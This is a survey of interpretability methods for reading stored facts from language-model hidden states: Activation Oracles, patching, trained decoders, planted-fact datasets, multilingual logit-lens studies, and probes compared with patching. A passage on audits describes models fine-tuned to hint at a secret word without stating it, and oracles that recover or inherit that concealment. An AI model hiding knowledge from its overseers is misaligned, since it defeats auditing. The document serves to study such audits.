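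The dataset has three versions. In the first, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and likes cricket. In the second, PersonaQA-Shuffled, the same names have attributes taken from other people, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, PersonaQA-Fantasy, the names and attributes are both invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

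The source text was "My name is Mohammad Aziz", which contains none of the attributes. The inspection prompts were phrases such as "The favorite sport of x". The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the six attributes.

| Method | Attributes that suit the name | Shuffled | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain patching | 23 | 12 | 0 |
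| Trained decoder | 33 | 4 | 0 |

In the first column, the trained decoder scored more than twice as high as the text-only baseline, but shuffling the attributes removed nearly all of this advantage. In Ministral, the trained decoder named the right country for every person when the countries suited the names, but for only 1% after shuffling, so its success must have come mostly from guesses based on the name. A readout can therefore beat a text-only baseline without reading any stored facts, for example because it was trained to commit to a short answer.

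In a further check, Li and colleagues gave the decoder states from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, then scored its answers against the original attributes. For countries, 94% matched the original attributes and only 3% matched what the model had been taught. The decoder evidently recovered the name and answered with the country it suggested, not the one the model under study had learned.

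Plain patching scored 12% on the shuffled facts, mostly from sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers. A text-only model given the same number of attempts scored nearly as well, so luck explains most of the 12%.

The fictional version removes both kinds of guessing, because no pretrained model would produce an invented word like "Zephyrball" by guessing. Every method scored zero on this version, even though the model under study had learned many of these facts. When Li and colleagues prompted that model directly, its accuracy ranged from 50% for board games to 92% for music genres.

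### A decoding model that knows more than the model under study

If decoding models answer from their own knowledge, teaching them the facts should raise their scores even when the model under study hasn't learned those facts. Li and colleagues tested this with a larger fictional dataset of 200 people, in which each attribute had at most ten possible values. They taught the facts to the decoding model and took the states from an ordinary Llama that had never encountered these people. A method that reported only facts the ordinary model had learned would score zero. The trained decoder averaged 27% and plain patching averaged 37%.

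These correct answers are false positives, since they couldn't have come from the model under study, which lacked the facts. But the experiment doesn't separate recall from guessing. The decoding model had learned the vocabulary of this invented world, so it could have guessed some answers from among the ten sports, and patching again had many attempts.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied which model had learned the shuffled facts. They patched each name's state into the same layer of a prompt that described several people, as in the earlier work on how models combine a name's tokens.

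| Model under study | Decoding model | Accuracy at layer 1 | At layer 5 | At layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Taught the facts | Ordinary | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Taught the facts | Taught the facts | 31% | 35% | 19% |

When the decoding model had not been taught the facts, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the model under study had learned them. When both models had learned them, accuracy was already 31% with states from layer 1. A state from that layer contains little more than the last part of the name, so most of the processing that produced the answers must have happened after patching. The published figures don't include the pairing of an untaught model under study with a taught decoding model. If that pairing also scored about 31% with layer 1 states, the facts would have come entirely from the decoding model.

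### Activation Oracles on planted facts

Li and colleagues conclude that a decoding model may need to have learned from the same data as the model it describes. Activation Oracles provide a good test of this because their training is broader than the LatentQA decoder's. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA, with 100 people and 500 texts about each, because the original wasn't public. They chose the shuffled version over the fictional one because they wanted attributes whose names a pretrained model would already have learned.

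Each oracle was trained on states from an original model, then applied to states from a copy of that model that had learned the invented facts. The oracle, whose own weights had never contained the answer, received the states of "My name is Maria Silva" and a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoding model to about 14% for the full oracle. With Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%, although oracles trained on less varied data did about as well. These results count against the strongest version of Li and colleagues' conclusion, because a decoding model can apparently report some facts it never learned.

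It is harder to determine how many of those answers the oracle read from the states. Shuffling prevents guesses based on the name, but some answers are still more common than others, so an oracle that answered "soccer" for everyone would be right about every soccer fan. Training also teaches an oracle to give short, definite answers, so it might gain more from guessing common answers than the untrained model does. A stricter test would apply the same oracle to the same names in the original model, which never learned the facts, and measure how much the oracle's accuracy falls.

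The scores could also understate what the oracle can do, because the fine-tuned models did not recall the planted facts reliably. They answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the states may not encode the facts robustly. On the yes-or-no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the fine-tuned models. This is some of the better evidence that the states held usable information about the planted facts, since guessing popular answers should help less when half of the correct answers are "no".

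The oracle received the states of the whole sentence, so none of these figures measures accuracy from the subject state alone. The oracle did worse on this test when given only the state of the name's last token.

Another of the audits supports the same conclusion without using named people. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The prompt didn't contain the word, and the oracle's training hadn't included the fine-tuned models. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals.

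*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion. This criticism applies fully to the example of Michael Jordan's sport, but less to the planted facts and secret words, which were in neither the source text nor the oracle's training data.

### Changing the state but not the words

If an oracle works by text inversion, relying only on the words whose states it receives, it should give the same answer whenever those words are the same. Bauer and colleagues test this in AObench, their collection of evaluations. They give the oracle states from identical tokens that followed different passages, and check whether its answers differ meaningfully. For example, "She walked onto the court" could follow a passage about a tennis player or one about a lawyer. Their improved oracles did considerably better on this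 test than the original ones.

This is good evidence that an oracle uses information from the context that is encoded in the state. But the difference comes from an earlier passage, so the test doesn't show whether the oracle can read facts that the model stored during training.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use a related control for natural language autoencoders. A separate model reads a description and answers a question about the source text. The researchers compare its confidence in the right answer with its confidence after reading a description of a closely related text. If one text is "Alice lent Bob a book" and the other is "Bob lent Alice a book", a description that mentions only the lending of a book fits both texts equally well and gives no advantage. On three open models, training raised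 the average ratio of the first confidence to the second from roughly 2 or 3 to between 3 and 11, so the descriptions contained details specific to their source.

In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, 76–93% of the claims in the descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but one description called him Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

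That percentage is hard to interpret for stored facts. If the source text is only "Michael Jordan" and the description mentions basketball, Lek and colleagues' method counts the claim as unsupported, although it is true and the state may contain it. The measure suits claims about the text, and the researchers don't present it as a test of what the model has computed. The comparison with a similar case is easier to apply to stored facts. A description of Jordan's state should make "basketball" more likely than a description of Tiger Woods's state does. Even then, the sport could have come from either the state or the decoding model.

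### What a score of zero means

A correct answer about a planted fact is informative because it is hard to produce by other means. An incorrect answer has several possible explanations. The state may not contain the fact, perhaps because the model retrieves it only when a question requires it. The source text may not have activated the knowledge, which was fragile in Karvonen and colleagues' models. Or the state may contain the fact in a form that the decoding model can't express.

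The third explanation is especially plausible for the fictional facts. Fine-tuning may have taught the early layers of the model under study to add a new direction to the state at "Brixuna", and its later layers to turn that direction into the word "Zephyrball". The decoding model's later layers were not fine-tuned, so they would not have learned to connect the direction with a word that never appeared in their training data. The state could therefore contain every fictional attribute even if the decoding model scores zero on all of them.

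Li and colleagues provide a partial test. They taught a decoding model facts for 160 of the 200 people in the larger fictional dataset, then gave it states for the other 40, whom only the model under study had learned about. The trained decoder averaged 24% accuracy. It couldn't have recalled facts about these 40 people, so it was either reading their attributes from the states or guessing among values it had learned. Guessing would give 10% if there were ten equally common values, and more if some values were more common than others. A probe trained on the same states averaged about 25%, so the facts may have been only weakly readable.

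A decoding model can also fail when its starting weights contain the information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* studies models that have learned to hint at a hidden word without saying it. An oracle built from one of these models was very poor at recovering that model's own word, probably because it inherited the training not to say the word.

Using a decoding model from another family would reduce the overlap in weights, but both models may still have learned the same facts, and the change introduces new kinds of failure. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's states, accuracy on the six ordinary relations averaged 8%, compared with 64% when Llama decoded its own. The Ministral decoder gave Japan as paella's country of origin, although its weights presumably encode the correct answer, Spain. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) had more success across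 families, particularly with the general topic of a text, but precise facts remained difficult. When such a decoder fails, the cause may be the translation between the two models' states.

### Locating a fact and asking whether the model has it

Whether the decoding model's contribution is a problem depends on the research question. If the question is whether the single vector at "Jordan" contains Michael Jordan's sport, any recall by the decoding model after patching contaminates the result, even if that model is an exact copy of the one that produced the vector.

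Recall by the decoding model is acceptable if the question is only whether the model can produce the fact at all. Li and colleagues observe that patching a state back into the same model amounts to letting that model finish its own computation. If a copy with identical weights turns Jordan's state into "basketball", that is evidence that the weights contain the fact, provided that the inspection prompt doesn't supply the answer and luck isn't a plausible explanation.

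In one of their experiments, the source text listed a person's country and preferences and ended with "Their name is", and the aim was to recover the name. When both the model under study and the decoding model had learned the shuffled facts, patching recovered the full name about 18% of the time. When only the model under study had learned them, patching never recovered a full name, but part of the name appeared in up to 14% of cases with states from the last layers. In those layers, the model under study was already about to output the first name, so the decoding model only had to output it. It could not have continued with the surname without having learned about the person.

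The obvious alternative to a readout for finding out whether the model has a fact is to ask it directly. Karvonen and colleagues' fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people, so an oracle with 14% accuracy was a poor substitute. A readout is more useful when the model won't answer, as with the secret words.

Fine-tuning may teach a decoding model to make inferences that the original model doesn't make. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the Activation Oracles research, a model represents several facts about a user but not that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality might infer it from those facts. According to the summary, oracles "might be too expressive" for this reason, whereas a simple probe is less able to combine separate clues.

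### Controls for a new study

The experiments above suggest the following procedure for testing whether a readout finds stored facts in a subject state.

1. Confirm that the model under study knows each fact, using several question formats. If it fails on most of them, a low readout score says little about the method.
2. Run a text-only baseline with the same decoding model, the same training, the same number of attempts and the same limit on length. A tie means that the facts are unsuitable for locating information in the state.
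3. Plant facts that use familiar words, and shuffle them so that the names don't suggest the answers. Keep the decoding model ignorant of them.
4. Test all four pairings of taught and untaught models. The score for a taught model under study and an untaught decoding model measures what the state contributes. The score for the reverse pairing measures false positives.
5. Teach two copies of the model different facts about the same person, so that Mohammad Aziz likes skiing in one and cricket in the other. Read both states with the same untaught decoding model. If its answers follow the change, the name alone can't explain them.
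6. Check that the decoding model can express the answer. If it can't report "skiing" from a state whose source text mentions skiing, its failure on the planted fact is uninformative.
7. Reword the inspection prompt, and try one that suggests a wrong answer. When Li and colleagues asked about New Zealand's currency and added that it must be the shekel, the trained decoder agreed.

Where fine-tuning is impractical, Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that two existing models answer differently. If one model switches to the other's answer when given the other's states, those states probably supplied some of the information. Facts that became public after the decoding model's training cutoff but before the other model's could serve the same purpose.

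## Facts asked in other languages and the evidence for an English intermediate stage

Most experiments so far used English prompts and looked for English answers. When the prompt is in another language, the middle layers of many models project to English words, and the answer in the requested language appears only near the end. A readout that checks only for the Japanese word for Buddhism could therefore miss a fact that the hidden state contains. It is less clear whether these models actually process the prompt in English, and the effect is weaker in newer models.

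### The English "flower" between French and Chinese

The debate started with Llama-2, a family of Meta models whose training text was about 90% English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave these models lists of French words with their Chinese translations, ending with an untranslated word such as "fleur". They applied the logit lens to the last token of the prompt at every layer. The final layer correctly gave "花", the Chinese for "flower", but several middle layers gave the English "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

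To measure this across many words, they had to allow for the different ways of splitting a word into tokens. If $w_\ell$ is the answer in language $\ell$, their score for that language is

$$P(\ell) = \sum_{t \in \mathrm{Start}(w_\ell)} p(t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the logit-lens probability of token $t$, and $\mathrm{Start}(w_\ell)$ is the set of tokens that can begin the word. For "flower", the set includes "f", "fl", "flow" and the whole word, each with and without a leading space. Wendler and colleagues discarded words that begin with the same token in English and the other language, such as "photograph" and the French "photographier". The score can overstate the word's probability, because "f" also begins "fish" and "father".

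In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither the English nor the Chinese answer had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese took over in the last ten. The order was the same for German, French and Russian. It was also the same in the task closest to a factual question, in which the model filled a gap in a sentence such as "A ___ is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens".

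The exception was copying a Chinese word, where Chinese rose alongside English. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization may be the reason. All their Chinese words were single tokens, but only 13% of the Russian ones were, and the English intermediate stage seems weaker when a language has its own tokens for whole words.

### Translation or shared concepts

These results may mean that the model translates the prompt into English, works out the answer and translates it back. They may instead mean that the middle layers represent a concept that belongs to no language but happens to lie closest to the vectors for English words.

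To see how the second reading could produce the same projections, suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for the concept of a flower and one for how strongly the output should be Chinese. Let the token vector for "flower" be (1, 0) and the one for "花" be (0.6, 1). A state of (3, 0) gives "flower" a score of 3 and "花" a score of 1.8, so the logit lens returns the English word even though nothing in the state specifies English output. If a later layer changes the state to (3, 2), the scores become 3 and 3.8, and the logit lens returns "花".

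Wendler and colleagues prefer the second reading, that the intermediate stage is an abstract concept. They measured how closely the hidden states line up with the token vectors as a whole, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. The figure stayed at about 20% while English was the most likely language and rose to 30% when Chinese replaced it. Most of the state in the "English" layers therefore points in directions that barely affect the scores of any words. This is consistent with an abstract concept, but the model could also have translated the word into English and used the other directions for context. The logit lens can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures only how well a state matches the token vectors.

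### Averaging a concept over five languages

Patching is a better test because it shows what the later layers can do with a state, whichever words the state resembles. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used it to test whether Llama 2 7B represents a concept separately from its language. If it does, the state for the German word for "book" is roughly the sum of a concept vector $z_C$ and a language vector $z_\ell$. Averaging the states for "book" over $k$ languages then leaves the concept intact:

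$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If each language had its own unrelated vector for "book", averaging them would produce a vector that the later layers had never learned to use, and translation should get worse.

Dumas and colleagues took the hidden states at the word for "book" from five prompts that asked for translations from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They averaged these states and inserted the result at the word for "lemon" in a French-to-Chinese prompt, from a chosen layer onwards. When the starting layer was 15 or lower, the model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "book". The average worked better than a state from a single language.

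Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such improvement, which suggests that the gain did not come simply from removing noise. The result also held in several other models, including Aya 23 8B, which Cohere trained on many languages. In a further test, the model defined concepts from their averaged states about as well as it did when given the words themselves.

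These experiments are good evidence that the model shares representations of simple concepts across languages, but they don't show that the shared representation is independent of English. If the model had turned all five words into the English "book", their average would still represent "book", and patching would work just as well. The concepts were also everyday objects, so the results may not carry over to facts about entities.

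In an earlier experiment, Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the prompt at one layer at a time. The source prompt called for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt called for "lemon" in Chinese. With patching at any layer up to 11, the model still produced the Chinese word for "lemon". Patching at layers 12 to 16 gave "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and patching at later layers gave "libro", the Italian for "book". The model apparently computes the output language before the concept. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on factual recall found the opposite order, so translation may be a poor guide to how models handle facts.

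### Failures of recall and failures of translation

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 477 facts on subjects such as currencies, religions and musicians' instruments, and wrote each one in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. For each prompt, such as "The main religion in Thailand is", they used the logit lens to track the ranks of the English answer and the answer in the prompt's language across the layers of Llama-3.2-3B.

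The model answered only 21.3% of the multilingual prompts correctly. For the Japanese prompts it answered correctly, the English answer began to climb the ranking at about layer 10 and ranked first on average at layer 21. The Japanese answer overtook it in the final layers. These are average ranks, so they don't show that every correct answer passed through an English stage.

In 21.7% of the errors, the English answer ranked first at around layer 21, but the model never produced its translation. In the other 78.3%, the correct answer never ranked first in either language. The first group makes up about 17% of all prompts. A test that accepted answers only in the prompt's language would count those facts as missing.

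#### Repairing the translation

When Lu and colleagues gave the model the English answers and asked for translations, it got 56.1% right, so it wasn't simply bad at translating. The same late MLP layers handled the translation in both tasks, but their activity was only partly alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.5.

Lu and colleagues therefore computed the average difference between the hidden states in the two tasks:

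$$\Delta = \bar{h}_{\text{translation}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}$$

They added this vector to the last token's state at layer 21 whenever the model answered a factual question. When the correct English answer was present in the middle layers, the final answer was correct 67.7% of the time, up from 39.6% without the vector. Chinese, Japanese and Korean gained the most.

#### Repairing the recall

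For the other group of errors, Lu and colleagues looked at an earlier step. At the last token of an English prompt, the word for the relation, such as "religion", often reaches first place before the answer does. The relation word ranked first at layer 16 for 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in other languages. Lu and colleagues then took prompts that began with five solved examples, averaged their hidden states, and inserted the average at layer 3 of prompts without examples. This raised the share of relation words and English answers that reached first place.

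Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by up to 37.6 points in the language with the lowest original accuracy. Each vector was the same for every question, so it couldn't have supplied a specific answer, such as the main religion of Thailand. This is strong evidence that the weights contained many of the facts the model had failed to produce.

The 78.3% therefore does not measure missing knowledge. Some of those prompts may have failed because the model didn't recognise what was being asked, and putting five examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors. A fixed vector might also favour common answers, which could explain part of the gain. The study covers one small model, and results may differ in models with more multilingual training.

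### Capital cities between two languages

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) compared a model's hidden states for the same facts about capital cities in English, German, Dutch and French. They corrupted the hidden states, restored them one at a time, and found that the states that mattered for an answer were in similar layers in all four languages.

They then mixed the states from two versions of a question, such as "The capital of Canada is" in English and Dutch:

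$$h_\alpha = \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

As $\alpha$ changed, accuracy generally stayed between the model's accuracies in the two languages, so mixing did little to impair recall of the fact. The models tended to answer in English. Schut and colleagues conclude that languages share a representation of the fact, and that the model is biased towards English when it produces the answer.

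The mixture is a weaker test than the average over five languages. Both original states lead to Ottawa, so even two separate representations might each contribute enough for a correct answer. Ottawa also has the same name in all four languages, and only a capital whose name changes, such as Vienna ("Wien" in German), can show which language the answer is in.

Schut and colleagues argue against a universal concept space, mainly on the basis of a steering experiment. They added vectors to the hidden states to make models write about a given topic in a given language. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. They argue that if concepts were fully shared, vectors from every language should work equally well. But a model that has learned English best may produce less noisy vectors from English sentences, even if vectors from all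 languages represent the same concept.

When the models wrote freely, nouns and verbs often appeared in English in earlier layers, but in Llama 3.1 and Aya, words such as "the" and "of" appeared in English far less often. Attributes are usually nouns or names, which is a reason to expect them to appear in English too.

### Models trained on more languages

The English signal depends on what a model has learned. For Mandarin text, Schut and colleagues found English equivalents in the earlier layers for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B but only 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of their four models.

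Another training language can also serve as the intermediate language in place of English. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (*Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, 2024) studied LLM-jp, whose training text was half English and half Japanese. On Japanese tasks that involved no translation, its middle layers projected mainly to Japanese, with almost no English. On gap-filling tasks in other languages, Japanese was more prominent for Chinese, and English for French. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, 2025) found several languages at once in the middle layers of Aya-23-8B. Japanese words appeared when the model translated from English into Chinese, although English was still the strongest.

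Whether the middle layers favour English may also depend on model size. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions in many languages. They used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the answer options in the original language and in English. In the middle layers, the English options were more probable in the smaller models, and the original-language options were more probable in the larger ones. Only the original-language options appeared in the prompt, so copying could explain part of this difference. Even so, the English options usually gave more accurate answers in the middle layers, which is a practical reason to score them.

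### Three readouts of the same states

A weak English signal could reflect the model or the readout. To test this, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several readouts to the same hidden states in up to 12 models and 27 languages. They first repeated the translation test with known answers. English remained a strong competitor in Llama-2-7B, was weaker in Aya-23-8B and was weaker still in Apertus-8B, an open model built for many languages. The English signal therefore declines across these models even when the measure stays the same.

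They then used exam questions without a fixed list of answers. For the logit lens and the tuned lens, they generated short continuations from intermediate layers and identified the language with a separate program. They compared the results with those of a geometric classifier. At each layer, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to each language's hidden states, using up to 100 prompts per language, then calculated which distribution a new state most resembled.

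| Readout | What it compares the state with | Tendency in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Token vectors | More English |
| Tuned lens | The model's final prediction | The question's language |
| Geometric classifier | States from text in each language | The question's language, but sometimes another non-English language |

The gap between the logit lens and the classifier was clearest in models with moderate multilingual ability. In the third quarter of Llama 3.1's layers, the logit lens still gave English a large share while the classifier already favoured the question's language. In Apertus, when the classifier predicted a language other than the question's, it was almost never English. Bayazit and colleagues also compared the readouts at ten points during the training of two models and found that the logit lens and the classifier seldom indicated the same language.

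These results are compatible because the readouts detect different things. Halfway through a French question about Thailand, the state has to record that the text is French so that the model can continue in French. The classifier detects this kind of information, and it could return "French" even if the state represents Buddhism in a form close to the English word. The tuned lens tends to return the question's language because it is trained to match the final output, which rewards translating any English signal into that language. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

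None of the three directly measures the language a model works in. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer to check them against, and they made no interventions that could show which signal the model uses. For the exam questions, they also read states from the middle of the prompt rather than from the point where the model answers. Their comparison is therefore good evidence that claims about an internal language depend on the readout, but weaker evidence about the form in which a particular fact appears.

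Normalising the scores can also be misleading. Suppose the tokens for the English answer have a total probability of 0.002 and those for the French answer 0.001. Normalised to sum to 100%, these become 67% and 33%, which looks like a clear preference for English even though the model gives almost no probability to either answer.

### An English signal before the content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to find out when language and content each take effect. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the state of the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a good translation of a different sentence. Any effect that both states produced couldn't depend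 on the content of the sentence.

In Gemma-3-4B, both states switched most of the outputs to English at about layer 16, but the state from the correct sentence became more useful than the other only at layer 17. In a four-option reading test, the content also became readable at layer 17. Accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 when the state came from the same question, but stayed at about 26%, close to chance, when it came from a different question.

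The table gives the layers at which each change began in three models. The last column is for pairs of closely related target languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish.

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Related target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer conclude that models default to English first, then add the content, and settle on the output language last. If so, the first sign of English in the middle layers can't be a translated answer, because it comes before the content. These steps were less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English developed over several layers and the right sentence already helped slightly.

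However, the states that switched the output to English came from prompts that specified English output. The experiment therefore shows when that instruction takes effect, but not that a Japanese prompt produces an English signal by itself. The evidence for the last stage is also weak. Patching changed Norwegian output to Swedish, or Ukrainian to Russian, in at most about 12% of cases. The rest of the prompt still specified the original language, so later layers may have restored it.

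### Translations and aliases in the scoring list

For a test of stored knowledge, it matters less whether the middle layers contain English or a concept close to English. In both cases, an attribute can be readable in English when the word in the question's language ranks low. The scoring list for an attribute $a$ should therefore cover several languages and several names in each:

$$s(a) = \sum_{t \in S(a)} p(t), \qquad S(a) = \bigcup_{\ell}\,\bigcup_{w \in a_\ell} \mathrm{Start}(w)$$

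$a_\ell$ is the set of names for the attribute in language $\ell$, and the union counts a token shared by two names only once. For a French question about Thailand's religion, the list would include "bouddhisme" and "Buddhism". Dumas and colleagues took their alternatives from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, which gives "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" as French words for a shop. For a model such as LLM-jp, the list should also include Japanese names.

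As in the search for bridge entities, wrong answers such as Hinduism and Islam need lists of starting tokens as long as the right answer's, and in the same languages. These lists should exclude starting tokens that the right and wrong answers share. Zhong and colleagues instead score the whole word, feeding its tokens to the model one at a time and multiplying their probabilities at a given layer. This separates words that begin alike, but later tokens become easier to predict once the model has received the first ones.

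An English answer in the middle layers may also differ in meaning from the final answer. Zhong and colleagues asked models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan (April). They report that on such questions, the middle layers first gave answers that fit the culture of the model's dominant language, and later layers corrected them. A test should therefore score translations of the correct answer and of competing answers, rather than accept whichever English word ranks first.

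It also helps to score each language separately, because a combined score would hide cases where the attribute is present but the model fails to produce it in one language. For example, "Buddhism" may rank first at layer 21 even though the model then gives the wrong word in Japanese.

Almost all of this evidence comes from hidden states at the end of the prompt, so it is less certain that the same applies to hidden states at the subject's name. In a preliminary analysis, Lu and colleagues found that about 13% of tokens in subjects' names projected to English in intermediate layers. The true share could be higher, because they doubt the logit lens is reliable in the early layers, where models begin to add attributes to a name.

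## Training-free readouts and trained probes tested on the same facts

Reading an attribute without a trained probe saves the work of collecting labels, but it may be less accurate. In the best-known comparison, Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that plain patching roughly matched or beat a trained probe on 11 of 12 relations. However, their scoring rule gave patching many more chances to be right, and some of their probes had very few training examples. Later comparisons have other flaws, so it is still unclear which method reads more from a subject state.

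### Twelve relations in GPT-J

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested patching and a trained probe on 1,453 examples covering seven factual relations and five commonsense ones, such as the colour of a fruit. Both methods read GPT-J's subject states from five short passages per subject, and patching used inspection prompts that name the relation. For the probe, they trained a logistic regression for each relation and layer on two-thirds of the examples, tested it on the rest, and rotated the thirds so that every example was tested. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over source layers.

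| Relation | Probe | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Food's country | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| Company's chief executive | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Task done with a tool | 10.1 | 48.1 |
| Fruit's outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Substance's phase | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Product's company | 58.9 | 63.2 |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Fruit's inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 72.2 |
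| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Object's category | 65.6 | 54.8 |

Patching was significantly better on the first six relations, and the probe was significantly better on the last. The tests compare the two methods layer by layer, and every layer processes the same examples, so a tiny p-value means the difference is consistent across GPT-J's layers. It is much weaker evidence that the difference would hold for other companies or foods.

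The averages also obscure differences between layers. Patching beat the probe in early layers and did at least as well in middle layers, and nearly all its losses came in late layers. The probe could still read many of the attributes in those late layers, which fits Ghandeharioun and colleagues' view that late states shift towards the next word without necessarily losing the attribute.

### Attributes missing from the training data

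A classifier can't name an attribute that was absent from its training data. If $a_s$ is the attribute of subject $s$ and $\Omega_{\text{train}}$ is the set of attributes in the training data, then

$$\text{probe accuracy} \le P\left(a_s \in \Omega_{\text{train}}\right)$$

where the probability is over the test subjects. If 30 companies have 30 different chief executives, this limit is zero, however clearly the hidden states encode the names. The probe's 5.0% for chief executives is therefore mostly a result of the design. It doesn't show that a linear method can't read the attribute.

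The same problem affects seven relations that Ghandeharioun and colleagues left out of the main comparison because they had fewer than 15 examples. The probe scored zero on all seven, while patching scored 62% on capital cities, 68% on largest cities and 25% on people's fathers. They attribute the zeros to a lack of training examples, but for capitals more examples wouldn't help, because each new country has a different capital.

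Patching can name any answer, which is an advantage, but the comparison can't separate this difference in what the methods can output from how well each one reads the hidden state.

Even when attributes repeat, the probe needs enough examples to learn them. Six of the 12 relations had fewer than 40 examples, so each of those probes learned from fewer than 27. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, so a probe trained on so few examples can fit many accidental patterns.

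The number of examples seems to explain much of the variation in the probe's accuracy. Li and colleagues rebuilt the data for six of the factual relations and list 36 examples for foods, 128 for currencies, 176 for stars, 864 for products, 1,088 for athletes' sports and 1,344 for athletes' positions. Across these relations, the Spearman correlation between the number of examples and accuracy is 0.89 for the GPT-J probe and only 0.14 for patching. These figures are rough, because there are only six relations and the counts for GPT-J were different, but they suggest that the large gaps at the top of the table reflect a shortage of labels more than a weakness of linear probes.

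The athletes' positions are a better test, because there are many athletes and few positions. The probe was right 75.9% of the time with one guess, and patching was right 72.2% of the time with up to 28 guesses. For the stars' constellations, both methods were right less than a fifth of the time. This could mean that the states contain little about constellations, or that neither method suits how they encode this information.

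### Many texts against one label

Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted patching as correct if the 20 tokens generated after patching into any target layer contained the attribute, while the probe made only one prediction.

To see how much such a rule can matter, suppose that a relation has ten equally likely attributes and that a method guesses at random. One guess is right 10% of the time. If a model has 32 layers, as Llama 3.1 8B does, and each gives an independent guess, the chance that at least one is right is

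$$1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97$$

With GPT-J's 28 layers it would be 95%. A method that read nothing from the state could then beat an excellent probe. The effect is stronger when there are fewer possible answers. For example, a substance is usually solid, liquid or gas, and 28 independent guesses among those three would almost never all be wrong.

Real guesses aren't independent, because the 32 texts come from the same hidden state, prompt and model, and neighbouring target layers usually produce similar texts. If all 32 were identical, they would amount to a single guess with a 10% chance of success. Many texts may also name no sport. Patching had a measured success rate of only 46% in finding the right sport for GPT-J's athletes, so 97% is far too high, although the data cover just a handful of sports.

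The effect of extra guesses is still large enough to change a comparison. When Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, patching recovered 73% of athletes' sports under the any-layer rule. It recovered 16% when they took the state from layer 15 and inserted it only at the first layer. That combination of layers may have been a poor choice, so the difference may overstate the effect.

The scoring also favours free text in other ways. Twenty tokens leave room for more than one answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the correct answer was Sony, but the full text went on to mention Microsoft and Nintendo. They also found a case where patching seemed to name an invented attribute, but the match was only part of a longer, unrelated word. Repeated runs give the text more chances to match. Liu and colleagues ran patching three times per question and pooled the results, so 32 target layers could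 produce 96 texts for one state.

The choice of facts gave patching another advantage. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J produced within 20 tokens when given the inspection prompt with the subject's real name. So if the patched state identified a company, the later layers could supply its chief executive. The probe, however, had to find the attribute, or something correlated with it, in the state itself.

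### The same relations in newer models

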